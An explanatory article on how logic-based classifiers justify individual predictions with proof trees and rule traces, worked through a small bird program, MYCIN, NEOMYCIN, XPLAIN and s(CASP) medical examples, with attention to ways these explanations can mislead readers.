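# Proof trees and rule traces as explanations of individual predictions by logic-based classifiers

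## How a logic program classifies a case and records its reasons

A logic-based classifier derives a case's class from if-then rules and facts about the case. The rules may come from experts, as in MYCIN, a medical consultation program of the 1970s, or from an algorithm that learns them from examples. Either way, the program reaches each prediction by applying a chain of rules, which it can print. The printout lists the rule behind the result, the exceptions the program tested, and the outcome of each test. Its two main forms are the proof tree and the rule trace. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, a survey of explanation methods for one family of logic programs, classify such output as local explanation. A local explanation concerns one computed result, while a global one concerns the behaviour of the program as a whole.

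The classifier computes with the same rules that it prints, so every rule in a correctly built proof tree played a part in the result. A reader can still draw conclusions that the tree does not establish, as a six-line program can show.

### The bird program

The example below comes from *FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021), a paper about an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions. This version leaves out one of the paper's birds and labels the lines.

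```
R1   fly(X)  :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
R2   ab0(X)  :- penguin(X).
R3   bird(X) :- penguin(X).
F1   bird(tweety).
F2   penguin(polly).
F3   cat(kitty).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any individual. R1 therefore means that X flies if X is a bird and there is no proof that X is abnormal. A simple statement such as `bird(tweety)`, or its negation, is a literal. The part of a rule to the left of `:-` is the head, and the literals to the right form the body. A rule fires for a case when its whole body holds for that case, and the program may then conclude the head. A fact is a rule with an empty body, so it holds unconditionally. A logic program is a finite set of rules and facts.

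The word `not` stands for negation as failure. To evaluate `not q`, the program tries to prove q, and `not q` succeeds exactly when that attempt fails. *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) describes this procedure under its technical name, SLDNF-resolution. So `not penguin(tweety)` means only that the program cannot prove that Tweety is a penguin. If Tweety is a penguin but somebody forgot to enter the fact, the literal still succeeds, and the printout looks the same as it would for a bird whose species somebody had checked.

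R1 is a default rule, one that applies unless the program can prove a listed exception. Wang and Gupta call `bird(X)` the rule's default part and the negated condition its exception part. The exception predicate is `ab0`, short for "abnormal". Their algorithm learns the default first and then the exceptions. It generates names like `ab0` as it runs, so R2 alone defines what `ab0` means.

We classify a case by posing a query to the program. The query `fly(tweety)` tests whether that literal follows from the program. If it does, Tweety is classified as a flier. Otherwise, Tweety goes into the negative class, which has no rules of its own and contains every case that the rules for fliers don't cover.

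What "follows from the program" means needs some care once `not` is present, and the usual definition is the answer set, also called a stable model. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, set it out as a test on a candidate set of statements, M:

1. Replace the variables in the rules with the names of individuals in every possible way.
2. Delete each rule whose body contains `not a` for some statement a in M.
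3. Strike the remaining `not` literals from the rules that are left.
4. Collect the smallest set of statements that satisfies the resulting negation-free program. If that set is M itself, M is an answer set.

Suppose the candidate set M contains the three facts, `bird(polly)`, `ab0(polly)` and `fly(tweety)`. Because `ab0(polly)` is in M, the second step deletes Polly's copy of R1. Tweety's copy stays and becomes `fly(tweety) :- bird(tweety)`. The remaining rules yield exactly the six statements in M, so M is an answer set, and the only one.

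The bird program has just one answer set because it is stratified, meaning that no conclusion depends on its own negation. In this program, `fly` depends on the negation of `ab0`, and `ab0` depends on `penguin`. A program that isn't stratified can have several answer sets or none. Fandinno and Schulz give the pair `p :- not q` and `q :- not p`, which has two answer sets, one containing only `p` and the other only `q`. The single rule `p :- not p` has none. According to Wang and Gupta, FOLD-R++ outputs stratified programs, so each case gets one definite prediction.

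### Tweety's proof and Polly's failure

A proof tree has the conclusion at its root, and a rule, a fact or a failed proof links each node to the children that support it. A sub-goal is any literal that the program must decide to reach the conclusion. Here is the full tree for Tweety.

```
fly(tweety)               YES   by R1
├─ bird(tweety)           YES   fact F1
└─ not ab0(tweety)        YES   ab0(tweety) has no proof
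   └─ ab0(tweety)         NO    R2 tried, no other rule
      └─ penguin(tweety)  NO    no rule or fact matches
```

The left branch proves the default condition. The right branch checks for an exception, and the check succeeds because `ab0(tweety)` cannot be proved. Only R2 could prove it, and R2 needs `penguin(tweety)`, which no fact or rule in the program can supply.

For the penguin Polly the attempt begins in the same way and ends differently.

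```
fly(polly)                NO    R1 tried, no other rule
├─ bird(polly)            YES   by R3
│  └─ penguin(polly)      YES   fact F2
└─ not ab0(polly)         NO    the exception holds
   └─ ab0(polly)          YES   by R2
      └─ penguin(polly)   YES   fact F2
```

Polly passes the default condition because R3 makes every penguin a bird. The exception then blocks R1, and no other rule concludes `fly`, so the program puts Polly in the negative class. It also puts Kitty the cat there, but because `bird(kitty)` fails before the program checks the exception.

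### An interpreter that returns a tree with its answer

An interpreter is a program that uses the rules to answer queries. For every sub-goal, the interpreter below returns an answer and a record of how it reached that answer.

```
 1  prove(goal):
 2    if goal has the form "not A":
 3      (answer, record) = prove(A)
 4      return (opposite of answer, [goal, record])
 5    failed = empty list
 6    for each rule whose head matches goal, in order:
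 7      children = empty list
 8      for each literal in the rule's body, left to right:
 9        (answer, record) = prove(literal)
10        add record to children
11        if answer is NO: leave the inner loop
12      if every literal in the body got YES:
13        return (YES, [goal, rule, children])
14      add [rule, children] to failed
15    return (NO, [goal, failed])
```

Line 1 takes one sub-goal. Lines 2 to 4 handle negation as failure. The interpreter tries to prove A, reverses the answer, and keeps the record of the attempt as the reason. Line 5 creates an empty list for failed attempts. Line 6 loops over the rules that could conclude the goal, substituting the name of the case for X. For each rule, line 7 starts a list of reasons, and lines 8 to 10 call the same procedure on each literal in the body and store the result. Line 11 abandons the rule at the first literal that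 fails. If none fails, the rule fires at line 12, and line 13 returns YES with a tree node containing the goal, the rule and the children. A fact has no body, so the inner loop does nothing and line 13 returns a leaf. Line 14 adds each rule that did not fire to the list of failures. If no rule fires, line 15 returns NO with the whole list.

This is enough for the bird program, though not for every program. A rule for grandfathers mentions a person in the middle generation who does not appear in the rule's head, so an interpreter has to search for a suitable person and go back to try another if the first fails. The procedure would also run forever on rules that refer to each other in a circle. *The Art of Prolog*, a textbook on the best-known logic programming language, similarly warns that its own first interpreter may never stop if the goal does not follow from the program.

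Raw trees also grow quickly. The section *Implementing Knowledge-Based Systems* in the online textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* runs a four-clause interpreter of this kind, without negation, on a model of house wiring. The tree for the conclusion that one lamp is lit contains fourteen atoms (literals without `not`) inside nested brackets, and the textbook says that "it requires a skilled user to understand it". It therefore lets the user open one node at a time.

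### Proof tree and rule trace

When a rule fires, the interpreter returns that rule at line 13 and discards the list of rules it tried before. If it printed a line at each attempt, it would produce a rule trace, a record of the rules tried and the sub-goals settled during the computation. Tweety's trace follows.

```
fly(tweety)?              try R1
  bird(tweety)?           try R3
    penguin(tweety)?      NO
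  bird(tweety)?           try F1: YES
  not ab0(tweety)?
    ab0(tweety)?          try R2
      penguin(tweety)?    NO
    ab0(tweety)           NO, no rules left
  not ab0(tweety)         YES
fly(tweety)               YES
```

The sub-goal `penguin(tweety)` fails twice in this trace. The first time, the interpreter is trying to prove that Tweety is a bird using R3, and it then uses the fact F1 instead. The second failure supports the prediction, because the exception would hold if the sub-goal succeeded. Only the second failure appears in the proof tree. Someone who reads the trace as a list of reasons could wrongly conclude that not being a penguin counted against Tweety being a bird. The first failure occurs only because R3 is listed above F1. If the two lines were swapped, it would disappear from the trace and the proof tree would stay the same.

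In *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*, Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib (2008) criticize debuggers that print the whole search, including failed paths. In their example, s has two rules, `s :- r` and `s :- t`, and t is a fact. A user who wants to know why s holds needs the second rule, not the first. But an explanation sometimes needs a failed path. The failure of R2 is the only evidence for `not ab0(tweety)`, so if the tree omitted it, the reader would have to take the exception check on trust. Some systems therefore generate dual rules, which state when a literal fails, so that the failure has its own proof.

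### Why a negative prediction takes more to justify

Adding a second rule for flight, `fly(X) :- aboard_plane(X)`, leaves Tweety's proof tree unchanged because R1 still fires, but it makes Polly's failed proof incomplete. That proof must now also show that Polly is not aboard a plane, and it would have to show that each further rule for `fly` fails too.

Pontelli and colleagues build this difference into their definitions. For a true atom, one step of explanation is the body of a single rule that concludes it, with every literal in that body true. For a false atom, it is a minimal set of false literals that includes at least one from the body of every rule for the atom. The set is minimal in that removing any literal would leave some rule uncovered. They show that finding either kind of step takes time polynomial in the size of the program, so computing time is not the main difficulty. Negative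 justifications are harder for the reader, because they convince only someone who knows that the list of rules is complete.

Interactive tools leave some of this work to the user. AILog, the system the textbook uses for its dialogues, answers "how" questions from the proof tree and "whynot" questions from the search. The manual page *Whynot? Questions* on artint.info works through a failed query about whether Randy is Jane's grandfather. AILog shows the grandfather rule and finds that Randy is the father of Sally, which the user says should not lead to a proof. AILog then finds that Randy is the father of Joe, which the user says should. The user rejects the first of two parenthood rules, which is about mothers, and picks the second, which is about fathers. The search stops there because no rule or fact makes Joe the father of Jane. The dialogue locates the gap only because the user already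 knew which path should have succeeded.

One firing rule is enough for a positive prediction only if that rule has no exceptions. A default rule states its exceptions with `not`, and each negated condition holds only if every rule for it fails, as in a negative prediction. Tweety's positive result depends on `not ab0(tweety)`, so every rule for `ab0` must fail for Tweety. If `ab0(X) :- broken_wing(X)` is added to the program, Tweety's tree needs another branch showing that this rule fails too.

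### Three questions to put to a trace

A proof tree shows how the program derived its conclusion. In the textbook's section *Knowledge Representation Issues*, a user who asks "how" gets the rule that proved an atom and can then ask the same about each literal in the rule's body, down to the facts. The textbook uses "why" more narrowly, for a user asking why the system wants a piece of information, and the answer is the rule that needs it. "How" questions therefore move down the tree and "why" questions move up it, and both are answered only from the derivation.

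A derivation takes the program's rules as given, so it doesn't explain why they are as they are. *The Art of Prolog* distinguishes the meaning of a program, the set of statements that follow from it, from the intended meaning, the set that its author wanted. The program is correct if everything in the first set is also in the second. Given the facts `bird(olga)` and `ostrich(olga)` for an ostrich named Olga, the bird program returns a proof tree of the same shape as Tweety's. Every node follows from the program, but the conclusion is false. The program lacks the line `ab0(X) :- ostrich(X)`, and the tree can't show this because it is built only from lines that exist. If the rules were learned, the tree also omits the training examples that led the algorithm to choose one condition over another.

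Eiter and colleagues treat the question of why one literal holds and another does not as a separate kind of request. They cite Tim Miller's argument that people's why-questions are contrastive, asking why X happened and not Y. A failed proof does not always show what would have changed the result. Polly's shows one obstacle, the penguin exception, which rests on F2. Deleting F2 removes the exception, but it also removes the only reason to count Polly as a bird, so `fly(polly)` still fails. Replacing F2 with `bird(polly)` makes the query succeed, but the failed proof does not show this replacement.

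## MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

The bird program has all its facts before anyone queries it. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, gets most of its facts by questioning the physician during a consultation. The physician can enter WHY to learn what a requested fact is for, or HOW to learn how the program reached a conclusion or plans to reach it. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in knowledge-based systems, traces this style of explanation to MYCIN and describes it as still widely used.

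WHY and HOW grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's 1984 book, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed the LISP code of the rule behind the current question. At its weekly meetings, the group realized that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, let users repeat it to trace the reasoning up to the topmost goal, and added HOW.

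### Working backward from a goal

One of MYCIN's goals is to identify a bacterium grown from a patient's culture. The classes are kinds of bacteria, such as *E. coli* and *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives Rule 9 as an example. Its body has two literals: the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test), and it is a coccus (round). Its head is the conclusion that the organism is *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8 for the strength of the evidence.

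MYCIN resolves goals and sub-goals much like the interpreter for the bird program, but it can also ask the user for a fact, and it doesn't stop when a rule fires. Each rule may add evidence for a different class, so MYCIN tries them all and can end up with several possible identities for one organism.

As it runs, MYCIN builds what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. Each node records a goal, the question or rules that MYCIN used on it, and whether each rule fired or why it failed. This is enough information to produce both a proof tree and a rule trace. MYCIN uses templates to put its rules into English. Every rule is built from a library of 60 elements, each with its own fill-in phrase, so MYCIN can print the same rule that it executes.

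### Up and down the goal tree

Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which MYCIN asks fourteen questions about a patient and a bacterium called ORGANISM-1. MYCIN then asks, as question 15, whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The following tree shows why it asks this.

```
identity of ORGANISM-1?
└─ Rule 3
   ├─ culture came from a sterile source    established
   └─ category of ORGANISM-1?
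      └─ Rule 37
         ├─ Gram stain is negative          established
         ├─ shape is a rod                  established
         ├─ growth is facultative           established
         └─ not acquired in hospital        question 15
```

The user types WHY. MYCIN restates the question in full and then gives the goal one level up, which is to determine the organism's category using Rule 37. The printout separates the three literals MYCIN has established from the one still open. If the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, the rule gives evidence of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and 0.1 that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

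A second WHY moves the explanation up another level. MYCIN needs the category so that it can identify the organism using Rule 3. This rule compares the organism with members of the category on one further property and assigns evidence of 0.9 to a match.

MYCIN numbers the lines of its answers, so the user can go down the tree from any of them. The user can enter HOW 1.3 to ask about facultative growth, which means the organism can grow with or without oxygen. The answer is that Rule 27 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. Entering HOW 1.1 to ask about the Gram stain leads straight to the bottom of the tree, because the user supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

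These answers show which rule led to the question and where the rule's other literals came from. They don't show that the Enterobacteriaceae are already MYCIN's leading hypothesis, because WHY displays a rule that MYCIN is still testing. If the user answers that the infection began in hospital, Rule 37 will not fire. WHY also uses the word "established" for both reported and inferred facts. The user reported the Gram stain, while MYCIN inferred facultative growth, and a competing value has a certainty factor of 0.2. The user has to ask HOW to see this difference.

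A system can also infer facts that a reader would expect someone to have checked. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) includes a meningitis consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, someone with weak defences against infection. When the user asks WHY three times in a row, MYCIN shows three rules.

```
Rule 343   not a compromised host  ->  not immunosuppressed (1.0)
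Rule 395   not immunosuppressed    ->  no corticosteroids (1.0)
Rule 543   bacterial meningitis,
           corticosteroids, ...    ->  E. coli (0.4), two others
```

MYCIN asks whether Smith is a compromised host, and the user answers NO. When the user later asks about steroids, MYCIN replies that the corticosteroid clause of Rule 543 was already false. A further question leads to Rule 395, and from there back to the compromised-host question. MYCIN had never asked about corticosteroids, but had inferred as "definite" that Smith had not received them. A reader who saw only the reply about Rule 543 could easily think someone had checked Smith's medication.

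### What the certainty factors measure

A rule's certainty factor expresses how strongly one should believe its head if its whole body were definitely true. MYCIN also accounts for uncertainty in the body and combines the evidence from different rules into a cumulative figure.

The numbers beside the rules in MYCIN's HOW answer are running totals, which are easy to misread as each rule's own certainty factor. When a user asks how MYCIN concluded that ORGANISM-1 is *E. coli*, it lists Rule 21 with 0.47, Rule 84 with 0.55 and Rule 3 with 0.74, and adds that the user had earlier suggested *E. coli* at 0.3. Rule 3 raised the total by only 0.19, although its own certainty factor in the WHY answer is 0.9.

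The final 0.74 is not a probability either. For the same organism, MYCIN prints *E. coli* at 0.74, *Bacteroides* at 0.7, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.4 and five other bacteria at lower values. These eight figures add up to 2.51, but an organism has only one identity, so their probabilities could add up to at most 1.

Clancey also cautions that in rules about causes, the certainty factor generally mixes probability with costs and benefits, because it reflects how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment. An organism could therefore get a high factor partly because missing it would be dangerous, and the printout does not show this separately.

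### GUIDON and the questions students asked

Clancey learned how much these answers omit when he tried to teach with them in GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules in dialogues with medical students. Its designers expected the experts' rules and the existing explanation commands to give students most of what they needed. Clancey reports surprise at "how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student". GUIDON could show a rule and its place in the goal tree, but it could not justify the rule or explain the order of the questions, because MYCIN did not contain that information.

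Clancey therefore separated the trace from two other things a person may want when asking why. One is the strategy, the plan that orders goals and questions. The other is the justification of a rule, the reason its head should follow from its body, which Clancey calls support knowledge. Southwick illustrates the distinction with a car stalled by a clogged fuel filter. A trace includes the spluttering engine and the rule that links spluttering to the filter. A strategic explanation gives the reason for checking the fuel system first. A justification adds that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Later experiments compared how people respond to these kinds of explanation.

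### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under 8 years old. For a six-year-old, the complete trace has three steps: the user entered the age, the rule fired, and MYCIN excluded the drug. A HOW question about the age leads back to the user's answer, where the trace ends.

The program doesn't contain the medical reason. Clancey explains that tetracycline settles in growing bones, which permanently discolours the teeth, and that a physician should not give the drug because this is an undesirable change in the body. A reader who saw only the trace might guess that tetracycline poisons young children or doesn't work on them.

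The difference matters when the rule should not be followed. A physician who knows the reason for the rule can decide to accept stained teeth if the infection might kill the child. In the terms of the bird program, the physician can see that the rule needs an exception. MYCIN's rule has no such exception, and nothing in its trace shows that one is needed.

It is less clear how much of the reason a program should print. Each step in Clancey's chain rests on finer steps, down to the chemistry of the bond between drug and bone. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey suggests stopping at a concept the listener already has, such as an unwanted side effect.

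Clancey describes a program that tried this on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated each rule as part of a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus* meningitis, its explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible. The reader still had to know how the organism gets from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. Most rules supplied evidence for only one step of the story.

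### Why age comes before alcoholism

The same rule about alcoholism, Rule 535, shows how a strategy can hide in the order of a rule's literals.

```
IF    1  the infection is meningitis
      2  there is only circumstantial evidence
      3  the meningitis is bacterial
      4  the patient is over 17
      5  the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
```

The order of the literals does not affect when the rule fires, since all five must hold. But it does affect which questions MYCIN asks, because MYCIN tests the literals from top to bottom and asks its questions as it goes. With literal 4 above literal 5, it never asks whether a small child is an alcoholic, as it would if the two were swapped.

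Clancey calls literal 4 a screening clause. It rests on a social assumption, that people who are not adults are not alcoholics, but the rule doesn't distinguish it from the medical evidence. A reader of the trace may therefore take being over 17 as a risk factor for this kind of meningitis. The assumption can also fail. If a sixteen-year-old drinks heavily, the rule still stops at literal 4, so MYCIN doesn't ask about alcohol for this rule. Clancey notes that the link between age and alcoholism is not true by definition and should perhaps have its own certainty factor.

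The order of the first three literals follows a larger plan that the rule does not state. MYCIN establishes that the infection is meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, so it moves from general diseases to specific ones, as a physician might. It can print those two literals in order, but it has no record of the reason for the order.

Other sequences in the same consultation have no purpose. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. It checks for alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 comes before rule 543. The trace shows planned and accidental sequences in the same way, so a student who tried to learn diagnosis by imitating the questions would copy both.

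### Strategy in NEOMYCIN

NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN by Clancey's group, separates the medical rules from metarules, which determine what the program does next, such as which medical rule to apply. In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) describe a strategy of 74 metarules and 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis. None of the tasks or metarules refers to medicine, so the same strategy might work in another field.

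NEOMYCIN's answers to WHY therefore state the hypothesis it is testing. When it asks whether a patient named Mary has a fever, it explains that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later it asks whether a biopsy has ever shown granulomas, small clumps of immune cells, and explains that it is trying to decide whether Mary has tuberculosis, which granulomas make more likely. Both questions come from the task of testing a hypothesis, but a metarule for strong associations produced the first and a metarule for moderate evidence produced the second.

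A third question, whether Mary has been in hospital recently, does not test a particular hypothesis. NEOMYCIN explains that it is rounding out its information by reviewing her medical history in general. MYCIN's answers consist of medical rules and goals, so it could give such a reason only if someone had written the plan for that review into a rule.

These explanations are as faithful to the program as MYCIN's were. NEOMYCIN records each task it starts and each metarule that succeeds, and a WHY answer is essentially the condition that made the metarule apply. But the gap in MYCIN's explanations of its rules recurs with NEOMYCIN's metarules. Hasling and colleagues leave to future work explaining why a metarule failed, why the metarules are in a particular order, and what justifies them. In their trials, the strategic explanations were also of little use to people who didn't yet understand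 the medical concepts.

### Reasons that XPLAIN kept

William Swartout worked on the missing justifications, using a program that sets doses of the heart drug digitalis. Too much digitalis is poisonous, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports informal trials from 1979 in which medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could describe its steps but could not answer this, because the programmers had not included the reason in it. When a user asked why it needed the calcium level, it listed nested goals: to begin therapy, to check sensitivities, and to check sensitivity due to calcium.

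Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that writes the dosing program and records how it did so. XPLAIN starts from a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contains causal facts, for example that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The domain principles contain general methods. One of them is that the program should reduce the dose when a patient has a finding that adds to a danger the drug also causes.

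To write the dosing program, XPLAIN searches the model for facts that fit the principle. It finds two, low potassium and high calcium, and for each one writes an instruction to reduce the dose. It also stores the match that led to each instruction. When the finished program prompts for the potassium level and the physician types "why?", it prints the causal chain from low potassium to fibrillation, followed by a statement that digitalis acts in the same way and that the program will therefore lower the dose if potassium is low.

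This justification is more likely to be the real reason for the instruction than one added to a finished rule, because XPLAIN generated the instruction from it. But if a causal link in the model were false, XPLAIN would generate a mistaken instruction and a justification to match. When the method needs numerical weights, XPLAIN gets them from the developer, so its causal facts don't explain those numbers.

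### Clancey's second thoughts

MYCIN's developers had kept no such record, and Clancey later doubted that each rule had a single correct justification that could be written down. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes the earlier view as a search for objective documentation of why a rule is correct. Clancey now prefers the term "design rationale", meaning an account people give of a rule in light of how they have used it. As circumstances change, people can produce any number of rationales for or against the same rule. The useful ones record what was wrong with the previous version of the model.

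A justification can be false even if it satisfies the reader and the rule it accompanies is sound. In an example from the 1983 paper, medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has since discredited the explanation, but the sign and the memory aid remain useful.

Clancey also questioned whether the age clause would be clearer as a separate rule stating that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. MYCIN has no understanding of alcoholism in either version. Clancey still defended the distinction between strategy and justification, but would have taught with MYCIN differently. Students would have been given the program and challenged to find new cases in the clinic that it got wrong, and to explain why it failed. This exercise tests the rules against patients,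 which WHY and HOW cannot do.

### Conclusions that MYCIN did not draw

Scott and colleagues also describe a part of MYCIN that answers typed questions about a consultation, including contrastive ones. When a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1, it replies that only Rule 33 could have concluded streptococcus and that this rule requires the organism to be a coccus. When the user asks why the organism isn't a coccus, MYCIN answers that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

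This answer has the same form as the failed proof for Polly the penguin, and it also depends on a complete list of rules, which here has only one rule. MYCIN already had the organism's shape, so it never tried Rule 33, and the answer gives no information about the rule's other literals. The user therefore can't conclude that MYCIN would have identified a round organism as streptococcus.

MYCIN can leave a rule out of a derivation for reasons unrelated to the patient. For example, it did not use Rule 112 on ORGANISM-1 because the rule requires the organism's identity, which MYCIN was already trying to find when it considered the rule. If asked, MYCIN prints the full circular chain of reasoning, which passes through three other goals and three other rules before returning to the identity. A reader who saw only that Rule 112 had contributed nothing might think its conditions had failed.

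MYCIN can show how it derived a conclusion, provided the user keeps asking HOW until the answers reach facts that somebody entered. It only partly explains why it did not reach a different conclusion, because it names an obstacle without showing what change would be enough to produce that conclusion. It cannot explain why its rules are as they are, so a physician in the 1970s had to ask the people who wrote them.

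## A drug recommendation justified by s(CASP)

When a user asks why MYCIN did not reach a conclusion, it names a condition that failed. A more recent system, s(CASP), can prove the failure. Before answering a query, it generates dual rules for the program's literals and runs them like the rules the programmer wrote. In *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) print the resulting proof trees in English and try them on a program that advises physicians on chronic heart failure.

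Like the interpreter for the bird program, s(CASP) works down from a query. It returns only the part of an answer set needed to answer the query, so the tree for one drug leaves out treatments irrelevant to it.

### How a rule becomes its dual

Arias and colleagues explain dual rules with a small program about eye treatments. It has a single rule for laser surgery.

```
laserSurgery :- shortSighted, not tightOnMoney, not correctiveLens.
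```

The program recommends surgery to a short-sighted patient unless it can prove that the patient is short of money or should have corrective lenses. The duals follow in three steps.

1. Replace "if" with "if and only if". This step, called Clark's completion, treats the listed rules as the only ways to reach the conclusion. Surgery now holds exactly when shortSighted ∧ ¬tightOnMoney ∧ ¬correctiveLens.
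2. Negate both sides. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B". Surgery therefore fails exactly when ¬shortSighted ∨ tightOnMoney ∨ correctiveLens.
3. Write one dual rule for each alternative.

```
not laserSurgery :- not shortSighted.
not laserSurgery :- tightOnMoney.
not laserSurgery :- correctiveLens.
```

If a literal has several rules, completion joins them with "or", which negation turns into "and". Every rule must then fail, as Pontelli and colleagues also require for a false atom. If a literal has no rules or facts, its dual has an empty body, so the literal fails unconditionally. Some rules mention an individual who is not in the head, like the middle generation in the grandfather rule. For these, s(CASP) adds a test called `forall` to show that the body fails for every possible individual.

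### Peter's two reasons against surgery

The duals that s(CASP) actually runs are slightly longer. The version below simplifies their names.

```
D1  not laserSurgery :- not shortSighted.
D2  not laserSurgery :- shortSighted, tightOnMoney.
D3  not laserSurgery :- shortSighted, not tightOnMoney,
                        correctiveLens.
```

Each dual blocks the surgery rule at a different literal and requires the earlier literals to hold. D2 blocks the rule at its second literal, so it requires the first to hold. This ensures that no two of the duals can succeed together, so s(CASP) doesn't search for further proofs of something it has already proved. The requirement is logically unnecessary, since a lack of money is enough to rule out surgery.

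The example patient, Peter, is a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid to touch his eyes. The program recommends an intraocular lens, which is placed inside the eye, and s(CASP) proves this recommendation as follows.

```
intraocularLens
├─ correctiveLens
│  ├─ shortSighted            fact
│  └─ not laserSurgery        by D2
│     ├─ shortSighted         already proved
│     └─ tightOnMoney
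│        ├─ student           fact
│        └─ not richParents   no rule or fact
├─ not glasses
│  ├─ correctiveLens          already proved
│  └─ caresPracticality
│     └─ likesSports          fact
└─ not contactLens
   ├─ correctiveLens          already proved
   └─ afraidToTouchEyes       fact
```

Peter is short of money and is getting a corrective lens. Both are reasons against surgery, but the tree contains only the first. D3 would supply the second, but it requires `not tightOnMoney`, which fails. The order of the literals in the surgery rule therefore determines which reason Peter sees. Arias and colleagues suggest an option to print every derivation, which would require more search.

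Peter might wrongly conclude from the printed reason that he would have the surgery if he could afford it. Adding the fact `richParents` removes that reason, but the program then has two answer sets, one containing surgery and the other the intraocular lens. This happens because the rules allow surgery when the answer set contains no corrective lens, and a corrective lens when it contains no surgery.

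The repeated literals can also mislead readers. "Short-sighted" appears under `not laserSurgery` as if it counted against surgery, but it is the only condition for surgery that Peter meets.

### The heart-failure adviser

*A Physician Advisory System for Chronic Heart Failure Management* (Chen, Marple and colleagues, 2016) describes the original adviser. The program encodes a 2013 American treatment guideline, which is nearly 80 pages long and contains about sixty rules. It takes a patient's record and returns the treatments the guideline supports. Chen and colleagues tested it in-house against their own reading of the guideline and planned a clinical trial.

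The 2016 version returned an unordered set of literals, which Chen and colleagues admitted was hard to decipher. Arias and colleagues turned the answer into a tree. Their tree for ACE inhibitors, drugs that widen blood vessels, appears below with shortened wording and added line numbers.

```
 1  ACE inhibitors chosen
 2  ├─ ACE inhibitors recommended
 3  │  ├─ patient in stage C
 4  │  ├─ heart failure with reduced ejection fraction
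 5  │  │  └─ ejection fraction measured at 0.35
 6  │  └─ no evidence of danger in taking ACE inhibitors
 7  │     ├─ no evidence of past angioedema
 8  │     └─ no evidence of current or planned pregnancy
 9  ├─ no evidence that ACE inhibitors are excluded
10  │  ├─ diuretics concomitant with ACE inhibitors
11  │  ├─ diuretics recommended       (reasons omitted here)
12  │  ├─ diuretics chosen            (reasons omitted here)
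13  │  ├─ aldosterone antagonist incompatible
14  │  ├─ aldosterone antagonist discarded
15  │  ├─ ARBs incompatible
16  │  └─ ARBs discarded
17  └─ no evidence that ACE inhibitors are discarded
18  global constraints hold
19  └─ global constraint 1 holds
```

SWI-Prolog, a widely used implementation of Prolog, publishes a version of the adviser's code, which makes it possible to compare the tree with the rules. Line 1 comes from this one:

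```
chose(X) :- recommendation(X), not exclude(X), not discarded(X).
```

Its three literals produce lines 2, 9 and 17.

Lines 2 to 5 give the supporting evidence. Stage C means the patient has structural heart disease with current or past symptoms. The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. In SWI-Prolog's version, a measurement below 0.4 counts as reduced. The tree shows the measurement but not the threshold, so the reader can't tell how close this patient came to a different result.

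**Lines 6 to 8 cover absent contraindications.** The guideline code has two rules that classify ACE inhibitors as dangerous, one for a history of angioedema (swelling beneath the skin) and one for pregnancy. Line 6 holds only if both rules fail, and lines 7 and 8 record those failures.

Lines 9 to 12 concern a companion drug. Diuretics remove excess fluid, and the guideline generally combines them with ACE inhibitors. One rule excludes a drug if the program recommends its companion but the companion has not been chosen. To prove that this rule fails, s(CASP) shows that diuretics are a companion drug, that the program recommends them, and that it has chosen them. Only the last of these blocks the exclusion. Lines 10 and 11 appear because a dual repeats the earlier literals that held.

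Lines 13 to 16 cover the excluded alternatives, ARBs and aldosterone antagonists, which are two other kinds of heart drug. Here the repetition oddly makes incompatibility with ARBs appear as a reason for not excluding ACE inhibitors. The reason that matters is in the next line, which shows that the program has discarded ARBs, so the conflict doesn't arise.

A physician might take "discarded" to mean that something about the patient ruled ARBs out. But the code settles the matter with a pair of rules:

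```
discarded(X) :- not available(X).
available(X) :- not discarded(X).
```

Neither rule mentions the patient. Each applies only if the other fails, so s(CASP) may assume whichever one the proof requires. Lines 14, 16 and 17 are assumptions that let s(CASP) recommend ACE inhibitors.

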